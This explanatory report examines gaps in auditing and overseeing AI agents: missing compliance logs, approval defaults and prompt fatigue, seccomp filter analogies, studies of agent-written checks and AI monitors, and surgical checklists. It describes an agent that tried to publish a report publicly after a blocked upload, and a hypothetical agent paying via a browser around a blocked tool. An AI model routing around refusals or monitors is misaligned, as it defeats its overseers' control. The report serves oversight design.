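Claude Cowork was missing from Anthropic's main compliance records for months. Anthropic's *Release notes* record the launch of a plug-in marketplace and administrator controls for companies on 24 February 2026. By then, Cowork could work with files on a user's computer and use outside services. Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, in a copy archived on 27 March, stated that audit logs, the Compliance API and data exports did not capture Cowork activity. Anthropic told companies that needed audit trails not to enable Cowork for regulated work.

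The warning was clear, but it was on a help page and not in the log. Anthropic's *Access audit logs* lists 35 types of event, such as signing in, creating a conversation and uploading a file. Anthropic added 33 of them in September 2024 and the other two, both about data exports, in July 2025. None describes an agent sending a message or changing a file. An administrator who exported the log in March 2026 would have received a table of sign-ins and conversations, with no error or empty column to show that Cowork's actions were missing. Cowork was on by default, so a company could have this gap even if no one there had decided to use the product.

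In March, companies could partly monitor Cowork through OpenTelemetry, which covered usage, costs and tool activity, but Anthropic warned that it did not replace audit logging. Cowork became generally available on 9 April, according to Releasebot's *Claude Apps Release Notes* (2026). Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* announced more detailed records at the same time, including which files Cowork read or changed and whether a person had approved each action.

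These records depend on settings and versions. Cowork sends nothing until an administrator provides a collector. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* explains that current versions leave out prompt text and tool inputs by default, and that third-party skills and plug-ins appear under a placeholder name. A reviewer can therefore see that Cowork used a third-party skill or plug-in, but not which one.

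The same page describes a change that could cause schema drift. Some older versions of the desktop app logged prompts and tool inputs if the company had not chosen a setting, but updating the app stops this. An alert that searched tool inputs for a forbidden command could therefore stop finding matches after the update, even if staff and agents behaved as before. A company can avoid this by choosing the setting explicitly, although the setting does not apply to sessions that start on the web or in the mobile app.

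On 11 August, 137 days after the archived copy of the warning, Anthropic announced a beta for Enterprise customers in the blog post *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*. The beta returned prompts, responses and tool calls in one transcript per session. It excluded Claude Code on the web, Claude Code accessed through Anthropic's developer platform, and sessions run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Customers on the smaller Team plan still had only the OpenTelemetry records.

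A later version of Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* no longer labels Cowork as beta. For sessions on a user's computer, the transcripts contain what passed between the app and Anthropic's servers, so a change to a local file appears only if a tool call or its result mentions it. The transcripts also omit tool definitions and MCP server configurations, so they can't show everything the agent was able to do.

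According to Anthropic's *Visibility*, Anthropic captures sessions on users' computers only while their company has the Compliance API turned on, so the list also omits any session that ended before capture began. A company that used Cowork on its staff's computers in March but turned on the API only later cannot retrieve the March sessions through it.

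## How review forms and approval rules treat an unlisted action

Even when a log records every payment, somebody still has to review the payments or approve them beforehand. The office agent's company wrote its review form and approval rules before the agent had a payment tool.

### The payment on a review form

Suppose the form asks the reviewer to categorize each action and say whether it was correct. In a normal month the reviewer checks 200 messages and finds that 4 went to the wrong person. This month the agent also makes 40 payments, 2 of them to the wrong supplier, and the form has no category for payments.

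The reviewer might file the payments as messages, because the payment tool emails each supplier a confirmation. The form may also offer "other" or "not applicable". The reviewer may never see the payments at all, because the software that selects actions for review looks only for types on its list. The table assumes that the reviewer spots both wrong payments whenever the form asks for a verdict.

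| Treatment of the 40 payments | Actions counted as messages | Errors among them | Counted elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed as messages | 240 | 6 (2.5%) | None |
| Filed as "other" | 200 | 4 (2%) | 40 "other", 2 wrong (5%) |
| Marked "not applicable" | 200 | 4 (2%) | 40 "not applicable", no verdict |
| Never shown | 200 | 4 (2%) | None |

Filing the payments as messages does the most lasting damage. The records then show 20% more messages than the agent sent, and the 5% error rate for payments is averaged into a 2.5% error rate for messages. If an auditor later asks for the number of payments, someone has to reread all 240 entries.

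Recording the payments under "other" keeps them separate from the listed actions, and a jump from 0 to 40 would probably make someone ask why. But if the payments stop next month and the agent signs 40 contracts instead, the count stays at 40. A line of free text beside the box would show the difference, if someone reads it.

Answering "not applicable" for the payments produces the same error rate as never seeing them. A reader could learn of them only from the count of 40 such answers, which a summary can easily omit. A study of 63 public documents by Shi and DiFranzo contains a small, harmless example. Its results table has columns for four answers but none for "not applicable", so three of the six rows add up to 62. The text accounts for the missing document each time, but someone who read only the table would have to add up the rows to notice.

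Their coding scheme also suggests a fix. It separates "unclear", "absent" and "not applicable", and uses "absent" only when a control was relevant but visibly missing. A review form could distinguish "this question does not apply" from "this form has no place for this action". A monthly list of the "no place" answers would show the company which coverage gaps its reviewers had noticed. The list would not include payments that never reached a reviewer.

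### Allowing unlisted actions

An approval rule takes effect before the agent acts, so the software needs a default for actions that no rule lists. It can allow them, refuse them or ask a person.

If the approval rule allows unlisted actions, the 40 payments go out without a prompt or an approval record. The approval records then look the same as they would in a month with no payments.

Some products let administrators choose the default for tools added later. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, turns on all of an MCP server's tools when someone adds the server. Tools that the server adds later are also on unless someone has turned off the "Allow all" setting, according to Microsoft's *Add tools and resources from a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server*. In ChatGPT, administrators who choose custom settings can enable all actions that an app adds later, only those that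 read data, or none, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*. The read-only option would let an agent use a new invoice viewer immediately but leave a new payment tool off. Some apps don't support these controls, so administrators can only manage access to the whole app.

Linux has had the same problem for years. A program makes a system call to have the kernel, the core of the operating system, open a file or start a thread. A filter can allow or block each call, but new kernel versions add calls that existing filters don't list. Nix, a tool for building software, had a filter that listed only forbidden calls. According to Lix, a project derived from Nix, that approach failed in practice when Linux added `fchmodat2`, a call for changing file permissions. Lix prefers to list the harmless calls and refuse the rest, so that a new call cannot silently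 provide another way to do something dangerous.

### Asking a person

If the software prompts for approval, a person sees the first payment before it goes out. But prompting for every call to the office agent's eight new tools would produce 300 prompts a month, only 40 of them for payments.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of such prompts, up from the 93% reported in its *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The high rate doesn't prove that people approve by habit, since most prompts probably concern safe commands that a careful user would approve too. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they pay more attention to plans, although they may reject a plan because it is poor rather than dangerous.

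An experiment gives stronger evidence of habit. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

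The testers worked in a test environment, so they may have been less careful than people guarding their own company's money. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing the prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the fall during a session is hard to explain if people read each prompt with equal care. If someone at the office had a 13.6% chance of catching each of the two wrong payments, independently, both would go through 75% of the time (0.864²). With a 5% chance, both would go through 90% of the time.

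People also switch the prompts off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line program had written a rule letting some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic gives figures of 5% for rules that allow any shell command and another 43% for rules that allow a whole interpreter, such as Python, but doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. A rule that allows any Python program also covers programs the agent hasn't written yet, so the default gradually shifts from asking to allowing. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts.

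Since 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have used the automatic check unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. The broadest of these rules don't apply while it runs. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

If the office agent asked only about payments, its prompts would fall to about two per working day, few enough for someone to compare each with its invoice. This requires a rule that covers payments, and the company doesn't have one.

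### Refusing unlisted actions

If the software refuses unlisted actions, the first payment to the supplier fails. The company learns at once that its rules don't mention payments, but work stops until someone updates the list. Anthropic describes sandboxes, which isolate an agent's tools from the rest of the computer, as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure them for each new capability.

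Linux system-call filters can break legitimate programs when their lists fall out of date. Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, has a default filter that rejects any unlisted system call with a "permission denied" error, according to Docker. In 2021, glibc, a library that most Linux programs use, switched to a new call, `clone3`, to start threads. Docker's filter had no rule for `clone3`, so programs using the new version of glibc could not start threads.

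The error Docker returned made this worse. *seccomp: add support for "clone3" syscall in default policy* (Gravi and Berrangé, 2021) explains that the library treated "permission denied" as fatal, but would have gone back to the older call if it had received the error for a call that doesn't exist. Their fix made Docker return that error instead. They couldn't copy the old rule to the new call, because `clone3` keeps its settings in memory that the filter cannot inspect.

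The same library update stopped Visual Studio Code, Slack, Discord and Microsoft Teams from working on some Linux desktops. These programs include the Chromium browser's sandbox, which by default crashes a program that makes an unknown call (Hudson-Doyle, 2021, *Re: Electron applications all crash upon launch*). Chromium had fixed the problem about four months earlier, but the affected programs contained older copies. Users got them running with the option "--no-sandbox", according to messages that Dirsch copied into an openSUSE bug report. This turned off all of the sandbox's protection to get around one missing rule. Docker users had similar workarounds that removed the whole filter or gave the container nearly full control of the machine.

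A dispute in 2025 led to a permanent exemption for a new Linux system call, `uretprobe`. Linux developers had sped up a debugging feature by replacing its old mechanism with this call, but Docker's filter blocked it, and programs crashed when someone traced them. Birger (2025), in *Re: seccomp: passthrough uretprobe systemcall without filtering*, asked the filter's maintainer, Kees Cook, to let the call through regardless of any filter. Cook refused in January, arguing that policy belongs in each filter and that some programs might want to block the call. Birger replied that existing systems were breaking and that fixing them would require a new version of Docker.

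Cook had approved the exemption by February. The version that Bader (2025) posted for Ubuntu under the same title includes the comment "Our single exception to filtering". In August, *seccomp: passthrough uprobe systemcall without filtering* (Olsa, 2025) added a second call under the same comment. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-21834* lists the original blocking as a security flaw because it could crash programs. The exemptions are narrow, but filters can no longer block either call.

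A rule can also fail when only the name of an action changes. *Seccomp implications for glibc wrapper function changes* (2017) describes a filter that stopped working after glibc began opening files with `openat` instead of `open`. Such a change would block ordinary work if a filter permitted only `open`, and would let programs open files despite the rule if it forbade only `open`.

This weakness is more serious with agents, because an agent may respond to a failure by trying another route. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the automatic check blocked the attempt. Anthropic's software instructs Claude not to work around a refusal, and goes back to asking a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If the office agent's software blocks the payment tool but allows the browser where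 the accountant saved the bank password, the agent may still be able to pay through the browser.

### Seven stages of one action

A company can have an approval rule, a log and a monthly review and still have no way to stop a payment. Shi and DiFranzo therefore propose following one action through seven stages, starting with permission for the action and ending with a challenge by someone it affects. Here is what might happen to a payment at each stage in the invented office.

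| Stage | Question about the payment | Answer at the office |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Who authorised it, and within what limits? | An employee told the agent to "deal with the invoices" |
| Action | Which call had the consequence? | The call to the payment tool |
| Trace | What connects the request to the effect? | A log entry with the amount |
| Checkpoint | Where can someone still stop it? | Nowhere |
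| Validation | Who checks it, with what independent evidence? | A reviewer reads the agent's own summary |
| Recovery | Who can undo or repair it? | The supplier, by returning the money |
| Contestation | How can an affected person get a review? | No one has published a contact |

The same agent might pause for approval before it deletes a file. If a checklist's only question is whether the agent has a checkpoint, the company can truthfully answer yes, even though no checkpoint covers payments or messages. For this reason, Shi and DiFranzo argue that a list of safety features is not enough. Even a checkpoint that covers payments cannot stop one if the approval request appears after the money has left.

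Of the 63 documents in the sample, 40 mentioned something like a checkpoint without clearly saying when it happened or which actions it covered. Only 4 clearly described an independent check of the agent's work, 2 a way to repair the effects, and 1 a way for someone to challenge an action. One main coder made these judgements, and the sample favoured technically detailed documents.

Shi and DiFranzo haven't tested the seven-stage inspection method on working systems, and it depends on somebody knowing that the agent can make payments. They recommend going through the stages for each class of action before deployment, with separate classes for external messages and financial transactions. A new payment tool would then come under existing checks if someone assigned it to the right class. Low-risk actions that only read data may need few stages.

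### What agent-management products cover

Buying software may not supply the missing stages. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) compared 22 products for managing agents, using only public documentation. It rated each product's controls as "full", "partial" or "none" at four layers: the single agent, interactions between agents, human oversight, and the operation of many agents at once. The table gives the number of "full" ratings.

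| Product category | Products | Single agent | Interactions | Human oversight | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails and gateways | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Monitoring and evaluation | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Workflow and human approval | 7 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 1 |

Each category covers one or two layers well and offers little at the others. A company that buys a guardrail product and a monitoring product may be able to block some actions and record many, but still have few ways for a person to judge them.

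The division is less sharp than it appears in the table. If partial ratings count, 15 of the 22 products cover at least three layers, and 18 have some form of human oversight. A "full" rating was also easy to earn, because a product needed only one type of control at a layer, described in working detail. A product with a well-documented approval prompt could therefore get a full rating for human oversight even if it allowed every new tool by default. Telukunta and colleagues describe a second round of coding for their separate study of incidents, but not for this survey. The ratings are based on what vendors document, which may differ from what their products do.

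### Fixed forms and open-ended review

Any fixed form can miss a new action, so a company might prefer to ask reviewers an open question, such as "What did the agent do this month that affected anyone outside the company?" A reviewer who looked through the agent's work could mention the payments without having heard of the payment tool.

Fixed forms have advantages that an open question lacks. If 12 reviewers answer the same questions every month, the company can compare agents and notice changes. The form also reminds a tired reviewer of rare but important steps, and an auditor can see which questions someone answered and when. (Hospital staff, however, often tick boxes for steps they haven't done.)

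In an assessment form by Telukunta and colleagues, two assessors independently count how many controls on a fixed list a company has documentary evidence for, then resolve large disagreements. Interviews can help them find documents but don't count as evidence. This makes scores comparable, but a control that works without paperwork counts as absent. When Telukunta and colleagues used similar rules to score 35 companies' publicly described deployments, all 35 fell into the lowest band, a result that either poor controls or poor disclosure would produce.

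A fixed form works best for narrow tools. Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that software can check the operation and parameters of a structured tool call before the call runs. A check is much harder to write when an agent does the same thing by clicking through a website.

Open-ended review is far more demanding for the reviewer. According to Mitchell and colleagues, an overseer has to judge each decision as an expert in the task would, foresee unintended effects and follow a multi-step plan. The agent's reasoning, tool choices and results arrive faster than people can usefully read them. Two reviewers may notice different things, and an answer of "nothing unusual" doesn't show how carefully they looked.

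At ten seconds per call, reading all 10,000 of the office agent's monthly calls would take about 28 hours. Reading only the 800 calls to new or changed tools would take a little over 2 hours and would include all 40 payments made with the payment tool. The company could keep the form for the unchanged tools and use the open question for the rest. This split would still miss payments made through the browser, which is an unchanged tool, so someone should also read a sample of the browser's calls.

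An AI model can do some of this reading. Anthropic instructs its automatic check to judge what a command would do, including through any script it runs. The check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. It also follows a fixed set of instructions, but many of its rules describe effects, such as sending internal data outside the company, so they can apply to a new tool whatever its name.

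The order of the questions may also matter. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own view. A reviewer should therefore use the record of calls to answer the open question before reading the agent's summary or filling in the form.

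## Experiments on checks that stay silent after a change

Instead of relying on reviewers, a company could have the agent write checks that raise an alarm when something the agent's work depends on no longer holds. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) tested how well this works by having AI agents write programs with built-in checks, changing the conditions in which the programs ran, and counting the failures that raised no alarm.

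### How the experiment worked

Each program carried out a task without calling an AI model at every step. The agent ran the program, studied its failures and revised it. It kept a new version only if that version did the task better, and nothing in the process rewarded good checks.

The experiments used five kinds of task. Seaquest is an arcade game in which a submarine rescues divers, Kangaroo is another arcade game, and Craftax is a survival game. In service autoscaling, the program adds and removes servers so that a simulated online service meets its targets. In AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, the program compiles a daily report. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote the programs that produced the main results.

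The agent was instructed to list the conditions its rules relied on and write a check for each, to run at every step. A check could confirm the condition, contradict it or give no verdict. In AppWorld, one contradiction was enough to raise an alarm. Elsewhere, an alarm required at least three contradictions and more contradictions than confirmations.

The researchers then froze the programs and changed their surroundings. For example, new servers took 15 minutes to start instead of three, and a payments app swapped the sender and the receiver in its lists. Separate AI sessions that had not seen the programs wrote all but nine of the changes, and every change that the researchers kept left the task possible. A program counted as failing if its score fell below half of the original or, in AppWorld, if it produced fewer than half as many entirely correct reports as before. A failure counted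 as missed if the checks raised an alarm in fewer than half of the ten test runs.

### What the checks missed

Cao and colleagues compared the programs' own checks with two outside detectors, an outcome rule and a general monitor. The outcome rule raises an alarm when a count of successes, such as rescued divers, falls below half of the program's normal average. The general monitor learns the usual range of many statistics from 20 normal runs and raises an alarm when any of them leaves its range. The table gives the share of failures each missed.

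| Domain | Failures | Own checks | Outcome rule | General monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 168 | 52% | 7% | 5% |
| Kangaroo | 22 | 55% | 9% | 18% |
| Service autoscaling | 25 | 64% | 8% | 0% |
| AppWorld | 28 | 89% | Not available | 61% |
| Craftax | 8 | 0% | 25% | 0% |

The exact percentages are uncertain, with 95% intervals for Codex's own checks of 32% to 71% in Seaquest and 13% to 91% in Kangaroo. The AppWorld result is firmer. The researchers chose its definition of failure only after two earlier ones had produced too few failures, but they then repeated the test with 16 new programs, whose checks missed 95% of 112 failures.

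The outcome rule has an advantage because it closely resembles the researchers' definition of failure. Still, Codex could have written this one-line rule, and the rule did far better than Codex's checks in three domains. It doesn't work in AppWorld, where the program cannot observe whether its report is correct.

The general monitor's low miss rates came with more false alarms. Some changes did little harm, and the next table shows how often each detector flagged a program that still worked after a change.

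| Domain | Own checks | Outcome rule | General monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 23% | 11% | 69% |
| Kangaroo | 8% | 0% | 58% |
| Service autoscaling | 13% | 0% | 52% |
| AppWorld | 0% | Not available | 40% |
| Craftax | 32% | 7% | 100% |

In Craftax the general monitor was useless, since it also raised an alarm on 68% of days when nothing had changed.

Codex could usually repair a failure once something called it, even without being told what had changed. Among failures that had raised no alarm, it repaired 69 of 77 in Seaquest, all 37 in service autoscaling and all 55 in AppWorld. In replays of ten-day Seaquest deployments where the change came before day 4, the failing programs achieved 35% of their normal output if nothing called Codex. The programs' own checks raised this to 46%, and the general monitor raised it to 81%. Replacing Codex with a perfect repairer while keeping the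 programs' own checks added only one percentage point.

### Why the checks raised no alarm

One Seaquest program checked that the number of divers on board rose by one when the submarine reached a diver. Then a change made divers swim away from the submarine. The submarine never reached a diver again, so the check produced no result in any of the ten runs. Rescues fell from 3.6 per run to zero without triggering an alarm. The check was correct, but it covered only what happened after the submarine reached a diver.

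Cao and colleagues tested whether narrow coverage was the general cause by adding measures to the checks without changing the programs. Each measure was one statistic of one recorded variable, such as how often the number of divers on board changes. Adding measures known to respond to the change cut the rate of missed failures from 52% to 4% in Seaquest, from 65% to 4% in service autoscaling and from 48% to 20% in Kangaroo. Adding the same number of unrelated measures made almost no difference.

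The Seaquest checks could catch nearly all failures without advance knowledge of the change if enough measures were added. With 4 measures added at random, they still missed 40% of failures, but with 32 they missed 4%. The records therefore contained the signs of failure, but the original checks covered too few of them. But the random measures came from the general monitor's list, so the test doesn't show that an agent would have come up with them.

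A less demanding repair reused the checks that Codex had already written. An alarm for an unusual number of contradictions missed 61% of Seaquest failures. Adding an alarm for an unusual number of confirmations cut this to 15%, with false alarms in about 4% of normal runs. The researchers chose these settings on the same data, but the rule still missed only 11% to 20% of failures on other Codex programs. It missed 48% on programs by six other models. A company could monitor a review form in a similar way. If a question usually applies to 50 actions a month and then applies to none, someone should find out why, even if every answer on the form is correct.

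### Telling the agent what the checks are for

Outside AppWorld, the original instructions didn't say that the program would later run unattended. Cao and colleagues added a paragraph saying that only a broken condition could call the agent back, that the program would otherwise keep failing, and that an alarm in normal conditions would waste a call. New programs written with and without this paragraph missed the following shares of failures.

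| Author and domain | Without the paragraph | With the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, Seaquest | 69% | 6% |
| Codex, AppWorld | 95% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, AppWorld | 94% | 84% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5, AppWorld | 51% | 87% |
| gemma-4-31B, AppWorld | 86% | 100% |

The researchers had wrongly predicted that Codex would still miss many failures. All 16 new Seaquest programs checked that rescues continued within a time limit, which none of the programs written without the paragraph did. Without these progress checks, the new programs would have missed 70% of the failures. In AppWorld, Codex compared different ways of getting the same information, such as asking an app for a filtered list and filtering the full list itself.

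The three open models, whose weights anyone can download, still missed most failures. Mistral's 51% is misleadingly low, because half of its programs without the paragraph raised an alarm every day. A clear statement of purpose takes little effort and is worth including in any request for checks, but a company should test the resulting checks.

### Missed failures and needless alarms

Broader coverage reduced misses in Seaquest but greatly increased false alarms. After Codex had finished the programs, the researchers asked it to write separate monitors. With a plain request, the monitors missed 25% of failures and raised an alarm in 0.8% of normal runs. When the researchers asked it to record every kind of object and the range of every number, the monitors missed no failures but raised an alarm in 99.8% of normal runs.

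The high false-alarm rate may come from checking many numbers at once. If a monitor tracks 100 numbers that vary independently, and each has a 5% chance of leaving its recorded range in a normal run, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Telling Codex to keep only ranges that held on normal runs set aside for testing barely helped, and false alarms still occurred in 99.6% of runs. Codex typically tested on about six recordings, too few to show how much normal runs vary.

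The right balance depends on the burden of investigating each alarm. In service autoscaling, the general monitor was worth more than the program's own checks until the burden of each call to the agent equaled 3.7 days of the program's normal output. Calling a person may be a greater burden than calling the agent, and needless alarms can also cause approval fatigue.

False alarms also matter more when failures are rare. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks and 20 go wrong. A monitor that catches 95% of the failures and raises a false alarm on 3% of the other tasks produces 19 correct alarms and about 29 false ones. With only 2 failures, it produces about 2 correct alarms and 30 false ones. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found low precision of this kind in a monitor that reads an agent's internal states. They recommend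 using it to decide which runs people review first.

Better-chosen checks can reduce needless alarms while keeping most of the useful ones. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studied skills that stop working when outside software changes. Testing every version number and web address mentioned in a skill produced 40% false positives. The paper's tool tests only the values that the skill needs to work. It raised no false alarms in 599 cases and, with the best model, found 76% of known harmful changes and missed the rest.

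### Changed tools and new tools

Cao and colleagues changed the environment but left each program's set of actions as it was, so their results apply more to the office agent's two changed tools than to its eight new ones. In one AppWorld change, a payments app began listing only sent transactions unless the program requested both directions, which resembles the changed default in GitHub's server. But no program gained the ability to send money. The study also defined failure as doing the task badly, so an agent that finished its usual work and also made an unauthorised payment would have counted as a success, and the outcome rule would not have raised an alarm.

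Some changes to tools are easier to notice. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) covers changes that don't alter what a tool does, such as renamed parameters and outdated examples in descriptions. For the main model tested, software that validates tool calls could detect 20 of the 22 resulting errors in one set of tasks and all 45 in another.

When a software change affects results, a well-chosen test can catch many wrong repairs. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and SQLite. They built possible repairs for programs affected by the changes and tested them on typical inputs, which let through 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input, based on the release note, cut this to 6.5%, while the tests rejected only 1% of correct repairs. This gain depends on having a release note that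 describes the change. It was also smaller when one of the models, GPT-5.6-luna, wrote whole programs freely. In that case, the extra input reduced the share of wrong programs that passed from 71% to 48%.

### Missing evidence and misjudged evidence

Wider coverage helps only if whoever receives the evidence can interpret it. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, separated these two problems by tracing what AI monitors had in front of them when they failed. They used three tests based on software projects:

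- **Omitted requirements.** The researchers deleted requirements from a project's documentation, and the monitor had to find behaviour in the code that the documentation no longer mentioned.
- **Changed behaviour.** They altered five behaviours in each project so that the code contradicted the documentation but still passed its existing tests. The monitor had to find the changes.
- **Real sessions.** The monitor read a coding agent's work up to the moment when the user objected, without seeing the objection, and had to identify the decision that the user should have checked.

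The failure analysis covered three monitor models, each using a tool that groups related evidence and links it to its source. For each failure, Sun and colleagues checked whether the monitor had opened the right file and whether the relevant lines had appeared in its input. They attributed the failure to missing evidence if either check failed, and to judgement otherwise. Two other AI models separately decided which answers were wrong, and the table adds up the three monitors' failures according to one of them.

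| Test | Failures | Missing evidence | Misjudged evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted requirements | 893 | 201 (23%) | 692 (77%) |
| Changed behaviour | 471 | 122 (26%) | 349 (74%) |
| Real sessions | 171 | 0 | 171 (100%) |

For individual monitors on the first two tests, this judge attributed 19% to 31% of failures to missing evidence, and the other judge attributed 19% to 28%. The zero for real sessions is unsurprising, because in that test the monitor received the history all at once and had no files to choose. For changed behaviour, the analysis covers only failures to locate the change.

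For one monitor, Kimi K3, wider coverage alone would have achieved little. It missed 258 of the 484 omitted requirements, and in 62 of those cases it lacked the evidence. Where it had the evidence, it found about 54% of the omissions. If it did equally well on the other 62, it would find about 33 more, raising its overall success rate from 47% to 54%.

More evidence can also make the task harder. When the three monitors read real sessions without the organising tool, they cited a correct piece of evidence in 67% of sessions in the shortest third, but only 42% in the longest third. The longer sessions may have been harder in other ways too.

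Sun and colleagues' second category, "misjudged", is broad. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), which concerns monitoring a model's written reasoning, distinguishes information that is absent, information that is present but hard to understand, and clear information that the monitor gets wrong. "Misjudged" covers the last two, so a better layout might prevent some of those failures.

A monitor can misjudge even when it has the correct answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a jury of three AI models a piece of code, another model's security analysis of it and a reference answer. The jury graded 42% of one model's analyses correctly, less than the 53% it would have scored by giving every analysis the most common grade. Requiring quotations from the code didn't solve the problem, because the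 jury then accepted almost no analysis as correct.

Coverage mattered more in the Seaquest experiment because Codex could interpret the records once it had them. When it was later shown unlabelled recordings, it identified a changed environment in all 120 failing runs and in none of the 80 normal ones. The three open models recognised 62%, 50% and 10% of their failing AppWorld days, so giving them more records would probably have helped less.

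A company can make the same distinction among its own missed errors. If the office agent pays the wrong supplier and the reviewer never saw the invoice, the form needs to include it. If the reviewer compared the payment with the invoice and still approved it, a clearer layout or a reviewer who knows the suppliers might help more than adding another row to the form.

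## How surgical checklists fail

Surgeons have used a fixed checklist for much longer than companies have used one to supervise AI agents. Researchers have counted deaths before and after hospitals adopted the surgical checklist, filmed operations to see which items staff carried out, and interviewed its users. Their results show how often staff tick an item without doing it, and what happens when the checklist isn't updated as surgery changes.

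### Nineteen items and three pauses

The World Health Organization (WHO) published its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. Its 19 items are in three groups, and the operating team stops work to go through each group. Bekos, Bodner-Adler and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates*, describe the three pauses. "Sign in" is when the patient arrives, before the anaesthetic. "Time out" is after the patient is asleep, immediately before the first incision, and "sign out" is before the patient or the team leaves the room. At their hospital in Vienna, someone reads the items aloud to the whole team, a nurse ticks them on a paper form, and the form goes into the patient's file.

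Some checklist items check a fact, such as the patient's identity, while others start a conversation. Singer, Berry and colleagues list several conversation prompts in *Factors Associated with Effective Implementation of a Surgical Safety Checklist*: everyone gives their name and role, the surgeon describes the critical moments to expect, and the anaesthetist and nurses raise any concerns about the patient or the equipment. These prompts are much more open than the rows on the office agent's form, because a nurse can answer with a problem that nobody wrote down in advance.

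### Two studies with different results

A 2009 study by researchers from the WHO and Harvard made the surgical checklist famous. It compared patients treated before and after the list was adopted at eight hospitals in low-, middle- and high-income countries, according to the charity Lifebox's *Checking In On The Checklist*. Deaths in hospital fell by almost half. Many hospitals soon adopted the list, and the United Kingdom began a nationwide programme within weeks.

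Ontario's health ministry then made hospitals publish how often they used a checklist, starting in July 2010. Nearly every hospital in the province introduced one within just over two years, and most used a Canadian version of the WHO list. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, could therefore study ordinary hospitals that had not volunteered for a trial. They compared 109,341 operations before the checklists were introduced with 106,370 afterwards.

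| Study | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals, 2009 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| 101 Ontario hospitals | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither of the Ontario changes was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, so the checklist may have helped a little. But with more than 200,000 operations in the data, a fall of almost half would have been hard to miss.

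Researchers disagree about the reason for the difference. Urbach and colleagues point to weak evidence in the earlier studies. Before-and-after comparisons cannot separate the checklist's effect from that of other changes, including changes in how staff behave when they know researchers are watching them (the "Hawthorne effect"). They write that, as of 2014, no randomised trial had shown that the checklist works. Their own study has the same basic design and also lacks a comparison group, but surgical results tend to improve over the years, which would have made Ontario's checklist look more effective than it was.

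Chance and selective publication may also have played a part. After the change, six Ontario hospitals had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more. With 101 hospitals and the usual 5% threshold, about five would show a significant change by chance. A paper about any one of the six would have reported a success, and journals are more likely to publish successes. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) points out that five of the eight hospitals in the 2009 study had no significant improvement in the measured outcomes, so the average improvement may depend heavily on the other three.

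The patients also differed. Around 60% of the Ontario operations were day surgery, and a fifth were on the eye, so there were few deaths to prevent. This can't be the whole explanation, because patients who stayed in hospital had a starting risk close to that in the 2009 study. Their death rate still fell only slightly, from 1.71% to 1.58%, and the change was not statistically significant.

Others blame the way Ontario introduced the list. Turley, Elam and Brindle (2023), in *International Perspectives on Modifications to the Surgical Safety Checklist*, describe "little organized implementation" there and contrast it with South Carolina, where a statewide programme that included online seminars, team training and coaching in the hospitals cut mortality by 22%. Ontario required no formal team training, but 97 of its 101 hospitals reported a special intervention or educational programme, so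 "little" may be unfair. South Carolina's result may also be biased. Of the state's 65 surgical hospitals, 64 joined at least one activity, but only 23 finished what they considered the active period, and hospitals that finish such a programme may be better run in other ways.

Data from a Dutch hospital are weaker evidence that implementation matters than they first appear, because they partly reflect which patients got a full checklist. Staff completed the whole list in 39% of operations. Compared with the period before the checklist, the odds of death were 77% lower for patients with a complete list, 16% higher for those with a partial list and 57% higher for those with none. (Bekos and colleagues cite smaller differences from the same study, probably after adjustment for the patients' condition.) But it is hard to see how skipping a new checklist could make surgery more dangerous than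 it was before the checklist existed. Biffl and colleagues note that the Dutch staff were worst at completing the list in emergencies and for sicker patients, and Urbach and colleagues also suspect selection.

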